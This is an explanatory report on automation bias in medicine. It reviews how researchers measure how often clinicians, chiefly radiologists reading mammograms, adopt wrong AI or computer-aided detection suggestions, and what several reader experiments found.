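# How often clinicians adopt incorrect AI diagnoses and prescribing advice

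## How adoption of wrong advice is measured

Clinical decision support is software that offers a clinician a diagnosis, a finding or a prescription for a particular patient. Electrocardiogram (ECG) machines print an interpretation next to the trace of the heart's electrical activity. Mammography software marks suspicious spots on breast X-rays, and prescribing programs propose a drug or warn against one. Newer assistants built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, list possible diagnoses while the doctor is still questioning the patient. The clinician makes the final decision. Some of the suggestions are wrong, and researchers have been trying to measure how often clinicians follow the wrong ones since the 1990s.

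Automation bias is the tendency to favour a computer's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own reading of the case. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, credits the term to Skitka and colleagues, who reported in 1999 that students in an aviation simulation made more errors with an unreliable aid than other students made with no aid. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues in which people use the computer's cue as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that they accept the suggestion instead of carefully checking the evidence themselves.

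A clinician makes a commission error by acting on a wrong suggestion, and an omission error by missing a problem because the system did not flag it. In imaging, a radiologist who calls a healthy woman back because the software marked disease that is absent (a false positive) makes a commission error. A radiologist who passes over a tumour after the software fails to mark it (a false negative) makes an omission error. The distinction is less clear when the software labels a diseased scan "normal", because a clinician who accepts the label has both followed a wrong statement and missed a disease. Goddard counts such cases as omission errors. Anyone comparing papers has to check how these cases are classified in each one.

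Neither definition settles how to measure the computer's influence. A clinician who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake alone, because people often misjudge the cases that the software gets wrong. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets of people deciding with and without AI advice, four of them from dermatology and colonoscopy. They took the cases in which one person, working alone, disagreed with a wrong AI answer, and checked how a second person, also working alone, answered the same case. The second person gave the same wrong answer as the AI 53% of the time, without having seen the AI's answer.

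Coincidental agreement is the share of cases with incorrect advice in which clinicians give the same wrong answer without seeing the advice. A study that reports only how often clinicians agreed with incorrect advice counts those who would have made the same error anyway together with those the advice misled.

### Four study designs

Most of the evidence comes from reader studies, experiments in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of test cases with known correct answers. The designs differ mainly in whether they include an answer given without AI help and, if so, where that answer comes from.

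The most direct way to measure adoption is to record the clinician's answer, show the advice and let the clinician revise. Goddard's 26 general practitioners worked through 20 prescribing scenarios this way. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies the possible results by whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer are right. A person who is right at first and receives wrong advice can keep the right answer or adopt the wrong one, which is called a correct-to-incorrect switch or, in some papers, a negative consultation. A person who is wrong at first and receives right advice can accept or reject the correction. If the first answer already matches the advice, reliance cannot be inferred from the final answer. The scheme also omits clinicians who replace one wrong diagnosis with a different wrong diagnosis from the computer, which is possible only when there are three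 or more possible answers.

Researchers outside medicine favour this design. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI at the right moments, and 20 of them used a sequential protocol. Raees and Papangelis argue that measuring agreement alone doesn't show whether the person was right beforehand or what the advice changed. Only two of the 22 tested people with expertise in the subject or in AI, so the review is a better guide to method than to how doctors behave.

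Asking clinicians to answer before they see the AI's advice may understate adoption, because people who have committed to an answer may defend it, whereas much clinical software shows its suggestion from the start. Clinicians can also change their answer on a second look for reasons unrelated to the advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of examiners looking for disease in the esophagus, some examiners replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one even though the AI's suggestion was correct, and experts did so more often than non-experts. To measure how often answers change without advice, a before-and-after study would need a comparison group that looks twice but receives none.

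Another way is to have each clinician read the same cases twice, once with the suggestion on screen from the beginning and once without it. The two readings are separated by a washout period, so that readers forget their first answers. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends at least four weeks in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance for makers of software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images, and adds that longer gaps may be advisable. It also recommends randomizing readers, cases and reading conditions. Study designs vary, and in the colonoscopy data that Berger and colleagues reused, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips without diagnostic advice and then judged them again with it at least two weeks later. Because they all had the advice in the second reading, any benefit of practice would also appear in that reading.

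Repeat reading suits software that shows its suggestion immediately, and it lets each clinician serve as their own control. But doctors who read the same difficult scans twice without AI, a month apart, would not always give the same answers, so some of the apparent switches in such a study are ordinary inconsistency. The totals are more trustworthy than the individual switches, because inconsistency changes answers in both directions and, if the researchers balanced the order of the readings, affects both readings alike.

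Researchers can avoid the problem of clinicians remembering cases by randomly assigning clinicians, or individual cases, to advice or no advice, so that nobody reads the same case twice. Because each clinician then gives only one answer per case, the study can show a difference between groups but cannot identify which clinicians changed their minds.

To account for coincidental agreement, such a study must also record what the computer would have advised in the unaided group. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 simulated consultations, and the assistant ran in the background even when the physician could not see it. Where its leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 38.8% of consultations when the suggestion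 was hidden and 55.8% when it was visible, after statistical adjustment. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (P = .09). Cusacovich and colleagues interpret every match in the assisted consultations as adoption, which overstates it, because by their own figures about two thirds of those matches would have occurred anyway.

In the last design, clinicians never read cases without advice. Every clinician sees correct advice on some cases and wrong advice on others, and the researchers compare the two. Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms, 12 of which came with a wrong suggested category, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. The comparison shows that readers respond to the advice, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is harm from wrong advice, because correct advice also raises accuracy. When the errors come from working software,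 they tend to fall on hard cases, where clinicians would do worse even without advice. Choosing at random which cases get wrong advice solves that problem, but the difference still includes the benefit of correct advice.

### From agreement to influence

The wrong-advice agreement rate is the share of cases with incorrect advice in which the clinician's final answer matches that advice. Subtracting coincidental agreement gives the excess agreement, in percentage points, which estimates the effect of the advice. Its maximum depends on how many clinicians would make the mistake unaided. If 80% would, excess agreement cannot exceed 20 points, even if all the others adopt the advice.

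Economists who study political persuasion met the same difficulty when they asked how many votes Fox News had moved, since part of its audience would have voted Republican anyway. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define the persuasion rate as the share who act as the message urges among those who would not have done so without it. Carried over to wrong advice, the formula reads:

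share moved = (agreement with advice − coincidental agreement) / (1 − coincidental agreement)

This calculation assumes that clinicians who would have given the wrong answer unaided still give it after seeing it as advice. Those who agree with the advice are then this group plus the clinicians who changed their answer because of it. Subtracting the first group leaves the numerator, the number who changed their answer. The denominator is everyone who would have answered differently without the advice, since only they could have changed to the wrong answer.

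An invented example shows how much the measures differ. Clinicians make 100 readings without advice. Of these, 55 are right, 30 give the wrong answer that the computer will later advise, and 15 are wrong in another way. With the wrong advice on screen, 32 readings are right, 60 agree with the advice, and 8 are wrong in another way. The error rate is therefore 45% without advice (the unaided error rate) and 68% with wrong advice.

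| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-advice agreement rate | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Coincidental agreement | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Excess agreement | 60% − 30% | 30 points |
| Share moved | (0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) | 43% |
| Rise in error | 68% − 45% | 23 points |
| Net loss among initially right answers | (55 − 32) / 55 | 42% |
| Net switches among all cases, if a fifth of all advice is wrong | 23 / 500 | 4.6% |

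Agreement with the advice rises by 30 readings, but errors rise by only 23. On the simplest account, 23 clinicians gave up a right answer and the other seven exchanged one wrong answer for another. The advice changed those seven answers too, but the changes added no errors. The 43% and the 42% are close by coincidence, since the first is 30 of the 70 readings that did not already match the advice and the second is 23 of the 55 that were right. The 42% is also a net figure, so if some clinicians went from wrong to right, more than 23 must have gone from right to wrong.

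The assumption that wrong advice never puts clinicians off the suggested answer may not hold, because a poor suggestion can make a doctor think again. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, list distrust, annoyance and a feeling of coercion among the reasons a message may backfire, and they give limits for the share moved without this assumption. The original formula becomes the lower limit. The upper limit is agreement divided by (1 − coincidental agreement), capped at 100%, which in the invented example is 60/70, or 86%. The share would be that high only if all 30 clinicians who would have made the computer's mistake unaided abandoned it on seeing it advised, and all 60 who agreed came from the other 70. That is hard to believe of any real group of doctors, but smaller movements of this kind do occur. In the *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy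 and Examiner Confidence* data, five answers out of roughly 1,030 went from wrong to right after wrong AI advice.

So 43% is best taken as a minimum. There is a second reason to treat it that way if some clinicians in the advised group never looked at the suggestion. Jun and Lee show that the formula then gives only a lower limit on a message's effect on the people who receive it. This is a concern mainly in studies of routine care, where a busy doctor may skip the printed line, and much less so in experiments that put the suggestion in the middle of the screen.

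For datasets in which separate groups answered with and without advice, Berger and colleagues used a version of the same formula, dividing the actual change on each case by the possible change. When answers on a case moved away from the AI's, they recorded zero instead of a negative number. This slightly raises the average acceptance rate, because in small groups some cases will fall below zero by chance. For datasets in which the same people answered with and without advice, the researchers counted acceptances directly, among the cases where the first answer disagreed with the AI's.

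### Why the denominator matters

The last row of the table comes from the same readings as the first. If a fifth of all advice is wrong, the 100 readings with wrong advice are part of a total of 500, and the 23 net switches from right to wrong are 4.6% of that total. An author could truthfully report that the same clinicians agreed with wrong advice in 60% of cases, or that advice turned their right answers into wrong ones in fewer than 5% of all readings.

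Published adoption rates count different events over different sets of cases. Goddard reports that clinicians switched from a right to a wrong answer in 5.2% of cases, counted over all 520 prescribing decisions, although only 30% of those came with wrong advice. The 67.7% from a well-known ECG experiment is how often doctors agreed with the computer's wrong readings, including cases where they would have made the same error without it. The thirteenfold gap between the two figures is therefore not a measure of how much more readily doctors trust an ECG machine than a prescribing program.

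The averages reported by Berger and colleagues allow the same conversion on real data. When people's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, they kept their answer 80% of the time and abandoned it 20% of the time. These situations made up 13% of all cases, so wrong advice led people to abandon a right answer in a little under 3% of all cases.

The adoption rate also depends on how researchers score answers. Cusacovich and colleagues let physicians submit up to three diagnoses and scored a consultation as accurate if any of them was correct, but they checked only the first diagnosis for agreement with the computer's wrong suggestion. A physician who listed the wrong suggestion first and the correct diagnosis second could therefore count as both accurate and misled. In the colonoscopy data, "uncertain" counted as an error for both endoscopists and AI.

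An agreement rate calculated across all readings doesn't show how agreement varies among clinicians. A rate of 60% can mean that every clinician accepted the wrong advice in six cases out of ten, or that six clinicians out of ten always accepted it and the rest never did. Goddard warns that results counted by case may not generalize, because 520 decisions by 26 doctors are not 520 independent observations. For this reason, the FDA asks in its guidance for margins of error that account for variation among readers as well as cases.

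Rates over all cases generalize least well from the laboratory to the clinic, because experimenters have to include many wrong suggestions in order to study them. Wrong advice made up 30% of suggestions in Goddard's scenarios and 24% in the mammography experiment. The FDA guidance cautions that enriching a test set with diseased cases is likely to change how readers perform. It also advises manufacturers against selecting cases by how the software did on them, but a study of adopted errors needs to select cases that way. If the software erred in one case in fifty, the readers in the invented example would lose a right answer in 0.46% of all cases, provided they reacted to each wrong suggestion as before. They might well react differently, because someone who rarely sees the software make a mistake has less reason to check it.

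## Mammograms with deliberately wrong AI categories

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues made some of the AI's suggested categories wrong on purpose. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists categorized about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group got 20% right and the most experienced 46%. Because these figures compare wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, part of the drop may reflect the loss of helpful advice rather than harm from wrong advice.

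### What a BI-RADS category decides

The suggested grades were categories in the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, or BI-RADS, the standard scale for mammograms. Category 1 means that the radiologist sees nothing abnormal, and category 2 that any finding is benign. Category 3 is for findings that are probably benign, category 4 for suspicious ones, and category 5 for those that look very much like cancer. (Category 0 marks an incomplete examination and category 6 a cancer that a biopsy has already confirmed, so a reading experiment has little use for either.)

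RSNA, the journal's publisher, points out in its press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that a BI-RADS category is not a diagnosis, but the category largely determines what happens next. A woman in category 1 or 2 goes back to routine screening. In category 3 she normally returns early for another scan, and in category 4 or 5 her doctors will usually recommend a biopsy. If the radiologist enters 4 when the right category is 2, a healthy woman may have an unnecessary biopsy. The reverse mistake sends a woman with a suspicious finding home until her next routine appointment. Even when neither grade is clearly wrong, two radiologists who grade the same image differently can send the same woman for different follow-up. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) makes this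 point about trainees in particular.

Confusing category 1 with category 2 doesn't change a patient's care, and neither does confusing 4 with 5, since both call for a biopsy. For this reason *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, treats an answer as accurate if it falls in the right group (1–2, 3 or 4–5). Dratsch and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the exact category, so some of the wrong answers in their experiment may not have affected care.

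### Ten right suggestions, then forty mixed ones

Eleven of the 27 radiologists were inexperienced, eleven moderately experienced and five very experienced. The groups averaged 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years of experience, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023). All of them believed they were trying out a newly developed AI product, but no such product existed and the researchers supplied the suggestions. The researchers built a convincing screen on which a reader loaded a mammogram, ran an "evaluation" and received the result with a heatmap, a coloured overlay that the reader could switch off.

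The first ten mammograms all had the correct AI category, which served as training and gave the readers reason to think the system worked. Of the next 40, 12 had a wrong category.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct with right suggestion | Correct with wrong suggestion | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
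| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Of the 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion, a typical inexperienced reader graded two or three correctly, and a very experienced reader, with twelve more years of practice, graded five or six correctly. When the suggestions were right, the groups performed almost equally well.

Most of the inexperienced radiologists did badly on the mammograms with wrong AI categories, so a handful of unusually credulous readers cannot account for the group's low average. The standard deviation of their scores was 14 percentage points. It would have been about 40 if a fifth of them had graded all 12 correctly and the rest none.

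In the other 80.2% of cases, some of the inexperienced radiologists' wrong answers may have differed from the AI's suggestion. For example, a reader who sees a suggested category of 4 when the correct one is 2 could choose 3. The rate of agreement with wrong advice was therefore at most 80.2%, 75.2% and 54.5% in the three groups, and probably somewhat lower.

Dratsch and colleagues also calculated a "degree of bias", a score for how strongly a reader's categories followed the wrong suggestions. When the suggested category was too high, the inexperienced readers averaged 4.0, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2. These scores are not percentages, but they are useful for comparing the groups. Inexperienced radiologists were more inclined than experienced ones to raise a category because the AI had, which in a clinic would mean extra scans and biopsies for women who did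 not need them. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the overall fall, because the difference between the inexperienced and moderately experienced groups was only just statistically significant (P = .044) and the very experienced group had five members.

### A fall from what?

All 50 mammograms came with an AI suggestion, so the experiment has no unaided readings. The 2026 eye-tracking study in *Augmentation or erosion?* did include them, and its median sensitivity went from 71% unaided to 39% on cancers that the AI had missed.

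The figures still give an upper limit on the harm. Right advice is unlikely to make radiologists worse on average, so on mammograms of this difficulty they would have been correct at most about 80% of the time alone. Wrong advice therefore lowered their accuracy by at most 60, 57 and 37 points, and by that much only if the right suggestions had not helped at all. They probably did help, because radiologists with three years of experience would not normally be expected to score within three points of those with fifteen. The simplest explanation is that the right suggestions raised the weaker readers to the level of the stronger ones. If so, losing that help accounts for more points of the inexperienced group's 60-point fall than of the senior group's 37-point fall.

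Some of the fall in accuracy may also be due to differences between the mammograms. No reader graded the same mammogram under both kinds of advice, because 12 mammograms carried wrong suggestions and the other 38 right ones. The images could have matched across the whole group only if the researchers rotated the wrong suggestions from reader to reader, and neither the paper's abstract nor RSNA's account mentions a rotation. *Augmentation or erosion?* credits the experiment with strong internal validity, partly because it compares each radiologist with himself or herself, but that accounts for differences between radiologists, not between mammograms. If the 12 happened to be harder, their difficulty caused part of the fall. It is unlikely to explain most of the fall, because junior radiologists would have to get those 12 wrong four times out of five, and the others right four times out of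 five, on difficulty alone.

### How often radiologists disagree unaided

Grading a mammogram is partly a matter of judgment, and radiologists disagree about it even without AI. Cîrlig and colleagues had ten trainees grade 223 breasts unaided and compared their grades with the consensus of two specialists. Where the specialists had chosen category 4 or 5, the trainees did too in 72.0% of readings. In the other 28% they chose a category that would not normally lead to a biopsy. The trainees had at most a year of experience in breast imaging, but qualified readers often disagree too. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, describes an experiment in which 15 physicians assessed 900 lesions on breast ultrasound. Their unaided agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Ultrasound depends more on the operator, so this figure does not apply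 directly to mammograms.

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) is a closer match. This sister experiment was published a month after the first, and Dratsch worked on both. The team recruited 92 radiologists, about two thirds from Iran and the rest from Europe, who graded both breasts on 15 mammograms. The AI was again fictitious, and it gave wrong categories for 8 of the 30 breasts, six off by one step and two by two steps, half too high and half too low. The researchers used category 2 for all the normal breasts because 1 and 2 are interchangeable in practice, which removed one source of harmless "errors".

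Unlike in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists in this one had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, and in 16% of cases they didn't. They were right in 78% of decisions after seeing a right suggestion, 28% after seeing a wrong one, and 61% when they had not looked. Dratsch and colleagues found similar accuracy across all 27 of their readers, at 81% after right suggestions and 27% after wrong ones. If 61% is a fair estimate of unaided accuracy, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points, about twice as much as the 17 points that right advice added.

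The 61% figure is only a rough estimate of how accurate radiologists are without help. The radiologists chose when to skip the suggestion, and the correct answers they gave without it were mostly on breasts that were plainly normal or plainly abnormal. This suggests that the skipped cases were easier than average and that 61% is too high. However, the radiologists also spent less time on those cases, which may have lowered their accuracy. In about half of the skipped cases they had opened the heatmap, which a senior radiologist had drawn by hand, so they still had some help. The experiment also ran online and accepted screens as small as 960 by 540 pixels, and more than half of the participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week. Specialists at a proper workstation would presumably do better than 61%.

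Ordinary disagreement certainly contributed to the wrong answers. Nearly half of all over-grading in the online experiment occurred when a radiologist saw a correct suggestion and chose a higher category anyway. But disagreement cannot easily explain the whole pattern, because the errors tended to be in the same direction as the wrong suggestions. When the suggested category was too low, radiologists chose one that was too low 73% of the time, and when it was too high, they chose one that was too high 58% of the time. There were equal numbers of low and high suggestions, so on average radiologists erred in the suggested direction in about 66% of cases.

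If radiologists would have been wrong 39% of the time unaided, and if every one of those errors would have gone in the direction the computer suggested, which is implausible, the advice would still account for about 26 percentage points. If only half of the unaided errors would have gone that way, it would account for 46 points. Both estimates assume that the breasts with wrong suggestions were no harder to read than the ones on which radiologists skipped the advice, and both concern the direction of the error, not the exact category. The published percentages don't allow better estimates, but both suggest a large effect.

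Radiologists in this larger group followed suggestions that were too low more often than suggestions that were too high (73% versus 58%), which also complicates the finding about suggestions that were too high. A suggestion that is too low can leave a cancer without a biopsy. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also found no significant difference in error between radiologists with more and less mammography experience. Most of their participants read mammograms only occasionally, so the sample may have included too few specialists for an advantage to appear.

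### A 2026 experiment with an unaided round

Pascal Baltzer of the Medical University of Vienna wrote the editorial that accompanied the 2023 paper. According to AuntMinnie, he proposed continuing education, benchmarking of individual radiologists with feedback, more transparent algorithms, and AI that sorts cases in the background instead of advising on each one. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a similar experiment from 2026 by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, which improved the measurement by including an unaided round.

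Six breast radiologists, two at each of three experience levels, read 200 mammography examinations three times, at least a month apart. They read them first alone, then with AI, and then with AI and heatmaps. The AI was a real system, but the researchers shifted its suggested category by one step in 30% of the examinations without telling the radiologists. Each radiologist saw 30 of the altered suggestions before giving an answer and 30 after.

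When the altered suggestion came first, the radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%), but some of them would have picked the same wrong category anyway. When the suggestion came second, the researchers counted only radiologists who had been right and then moved towards the wrong advice, which happened in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%). The 180 includes every altered case, so the rate among readings that began correctly must be at least as high, and it is higher if any of the first answers were wrong. A third is therefore a conservative estimate of how often these specialists gave up a correct category, and committing to an answer beforehand did not protect them much.

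A third is still well below what one might expect from the 2023 figures. The altered suggestions were never more than one step out, which makes them less damaging but also harder to spot, so the effect on the result isn't obvious. It probably matters more that the readers were breast specialists. With unaltered advice, their diagnostic accuracy rose only from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with AI and heatmaps. If accuracy there means much the same as in the online experiment, specialists have far less to gain from right advice than occasional readers do, and most of any gap between their results with right and wrong advice would come from the harm done by wrong advice.

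Experience again appeared to help. The two juniors followed the wrong suggestions that came first in 25 of 60 readings (41.7%), and the two most senior readers did so in 18 of 60 (30.0%). With only two people in each group, one cautious junior could have erased this difference. Together with the 2023 experiments, the evidence suggests that experience gives some protection, but nobody has measured well how much, and the protection was not complete in any of the experiments.

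Most surprisingly, the rate of following wrong advice halved when heatmaps were on screen, to 17.8% when the advice came first and 17.2% when it came second. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues had found no significant benefit from heatmaps, nor from showing some participants a video about the pitfalls of medical AI. One possible explanation is that the Milan readers always saw the heatmaps in the third round, after they had already seen every examination twice. Another is a difference in how the two teams made the heatmaps. The Milan heatmaps came from the AI model itself, and the researchers altered its suggested category. If they left the heatmap unchanged, an attentive reader could have noticed that it did not match the category. A real AI error would not provide this clue, because the heatmap and the category would both reflect the same mistake.

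## Mammograms misread by working AI and older detection software

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured how ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme responded to commercial software's own mistakes. The Milan researchers, by contrast, had altered real software's suggestions to make them wrong. The ten readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They judged 60 mammograms unaided and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI system from Lunit. Cameras tracked their eyes. The software outlined any region it scored at 10 or more on a 0-to-100 scale of suspicion.

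The researchers picked the cases so that the software was wrong on nearly half. It missed the cancer in 14 (false-negative suggestions) and raised a false alarm in 14 healthy women (false-positive suggestions). It was right about the other 32, 26 with cancer and six without.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI, or from ten cancers to five or six. On the AI's false alarms, median specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%, or from three women in 14 to five or six.

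The same figures, turned round, give the rate at which readers agreed with the AI's mistakes:

| Median reader | Cancers the AI missed | Healthy women the AI flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Same mistake, unaided | 29% | 79% |
| Same mistake, with AI | 61% | 61% |
| Excess agreement | +32 points | −18 points |

With the AI running, readers shared its mistake 61% of the time for both kinds of error. Only a comparison with the unaided round shows that readers did worse with the AI on the cancers it missed and apparently better on the other cases. For the missed cancers, the AI turned about 45% of the readers' correct unaided readings into wrong ones (32 of 71 percentage points). This figure is rough because it comes from medians.

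The result for false alarms offers limited reassurance, because a typical reader working without the AI had already recalled 11 of the 14 healthy women for further tests. The false alarms could therefore have added at most three mistakes, so these cases were better suited to showing whether the AI helped than whether it did harm.

### Why readers trusted silence more than alarms

In ordinary screening, it makes sense to trust the software more when it finds nothing than when it finds something. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), a Swedish study, tested Lunit's software on its own with the alarm set at 40 out of 100. The software flagged 69% of cancers and 4% of healthy women. At those rates, if 10,000 women attended screening and 60 had cancer, it would miss 19 cancers and correctly clear about 9,540 healthy women,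 so about one in 500 clear results would be wrong. It would also flag 41 cancers and nearly 400 healthy women, so about nine in ten alarms would be false.

Almost every woman screened in a clinic is healthy, so a reader who dismisses many alarms and rarely questions a negative result would do well there. The readers had little experience with AI, but they knew from years of screening how rare cancer is. In the test set the same habit hurt accuracy, because 14 of the 20 cases that counted as negative for the AI were cancers.

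A false alarm is also easier to check than a missed cancer. A reader can reject a false alarm by examining one outlined spot, but has to search both breasts without help to find a cancer the software missed. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed annotations made by either another radiologist or an AI system. These second readers rejected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and found the cancer in 20 of 52 misses (38%). The difference could be due to chance, since there were only 52 misses, and the figures combine human and AI first readers. The second readers' odds of overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI, mainly because they rejected more of its false alarms.

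The better specificity may partly reflect agreement with the AI rather than healthy scepticism. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman in whom six of the ten readers marked a suspicious region unaided, but only two did with the AI. The software had outlined three regions in her breasts but scored them 35, 35 and 10, so she would have counted as negative at the Swedish threshold of 40. The low scores may have reassured readers, who may also have dropped regions of their own that the software had left unmarked.

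Taib and colleagues recommend that manufacturers focus on reducing missed cancers without adding marks, since readers may dismiss false alarms anyway. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks on screen to 34 seconds with four or more. The advice is reasonable for software that outlines regions and scores them, but it would be riskier for software that proposes a BI-RADS category, because radiologists in the online experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues often followed categories that were too high.

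### What the eye tracking adds

On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses in which the eye rests on one spot) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Their fixations were also slightly shorter with the AI, at 0.54 seconds against 0.56, but published accounts differ on which cases this applies to. AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, while the researchers' conference abstract reports them for the false alarms. The wording of the full paper in *Radiology* supports the abstract, because it describes "a quicker, more superficial review of FP [false positive] prompts" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

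Pesapane, who led the Milan experiment, uses the gaze data to explain the missed cancers. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* he writes that the search itself contracted. The measured change seems too small to explain why a reader missed four or five cancers out of 14, since 0.03 fewer fixations per second is less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. Perhaps the readers looked at many of the tumours but decided they were harmless because the software had not marked them. The fixation rate for a whole case cannot show whether a reader never looked at a tumour or looked at it and dismissed it.

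According to Taib and colleagues, readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. This is odd because the readers had no way of knowing when it was wrong. If seeing no AI marks makes readers search less, they should also search less when the woman is healthy. The set included only six healthy women whom the AI had correctly cleared, probably too few to show such an effect.

### Reading order, case mix and sample size

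All ten readers worked first without the AI and then with it. Practice would normally improve the second round, so it cannot easily explain a loss of 32 points. A general reluctance to recall women could explain it, because that would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as happened here. Readers who had recalled most of the women in the first round might have recalled fewer in the second for reasons unrelated to the software.

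Cancer was present in 40 of the 60 cases, whereas fewer than one woman in a hundred has it in ordinary screening. This matters because people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, as Jeremy Wolfe pointed out in an editorial reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025). In the Swedish study, Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women who had a cancer diagnosis within two years. The radiologists who originally read them in routine screening had caught 61% of the cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. When three study radiologists read the same 758 images unaided as a set, they caught 81% and cleared only 67%. The two groups were different people, and only the original radiologists knew about symptoms and past biopsies, but the case mix probably explains much of the 20- and 31-point differences.

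In a normal clinic, the British readers would probably also have caught fewer than 71% of the AI's missed cancers, and so would have had fewer correct detections to lose. But they might have checked the software less. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns in an editorial, quoted by Hall, that even experienced radiologists used to good AI may overlook a change in its performance after an update. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) summarizes laboratory experiments in which accurate detection software reduced the tendency to miss rare targets and inaccurate software increased missed cancers. Participants relied on the software more or less depending on what the researchers told them about it.

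The researchers compared each reader's two rounds with a rank test, and AuntMinnie reports a p-value of 0.002 for the fall in sensitivity. With ten readers, the test can give a value that low only if all ten changed in the same direction, so every one of them presumably caught fewer of these cancers with the AI. The small number of cancers, 14, is a bigger limitation than the small number of readers. A different 14, or another company's software, might have produced a much larger or smaller fall.

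### Older detection software

In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (2004), Alberdi and colleagues found a similar effect with a design that avoids the problem of reading order. Twenty British readers judged 60 sets of mammograms with the help of CAD, an earlier generation of software that marked suspicious spots. Thirty of the sets contained cancer, and the software had gone wrong on half of those, an unusually high share that the researchers chose deliberately. Another 19 readers then judged the same cases without the software.

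Readers with CAD caught 21% of the cancers that the software had failed to mark, and readers without it caught 46%. The excess agreement is 25 points and the share moved is 54%, close to the 32 points and 45% for the British readers of 2026. Nobody read the cases twice, so practice or boredom from a second reading can't explain the gap. A difference in skill between the two groups could explain some of it, because the researchers did not assign readers at random. They recruited the second group later, to clarify unexpected results from the first.

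In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed a British trial to find out which readers CAD had harmed. In the trial, 50 readers had interpreted 180 mammograms, including 60 cancer cases, both with and without CAD. The original analysis had found no significant effect on average. Povyakalo's team graded each cancer by how many readers missed it and each reader by how well they distinguished cancers from healthy breasts. They then estimated how CAD changed the chance of a correct decision at each level of difficulty and skill.

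CAD raised the 44 less discriminating readers' sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8) on the 45 easier cancers, most of which the software had marked. It lowered the six best readers' sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). On average, the best readers each missed about two more of the 15 difficult cancers with CAD, while the others each found less than one more of the 45 easier ones.

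This seems to contradict Dratsch and colleagues' experiments with invented AI categories, in which the least experienced radiologists did worst. But when the software fails to mark a difficult cancer, it can mislead only readers who would otherwise have caught it, and weak readers would probably have missed it anyway. Discriminating ability is also not the same as years of experience. The finding about strong readers still needs repeating, because it rests on six people and the researchers set the group boundaries after seeing the data.

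American clinics widely adopted computer-aided detection, and insurers paid for it. Pesapane writes that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show the expected benefit. He blames both how doctors read mammograms with the software and how researchers had evaluated it.

### Fewer recalls, right and wrong

The Swedish radiologists read their 758 mammograms again after six weeks, with Lunit's marks and scores on screen. Their sensitivity fell six percentage points, from 81% to 75%, and their specificity rose 19 points, from 67% to 86%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues report these changes in relative terms, as a 7% decrease and a 28% increase.

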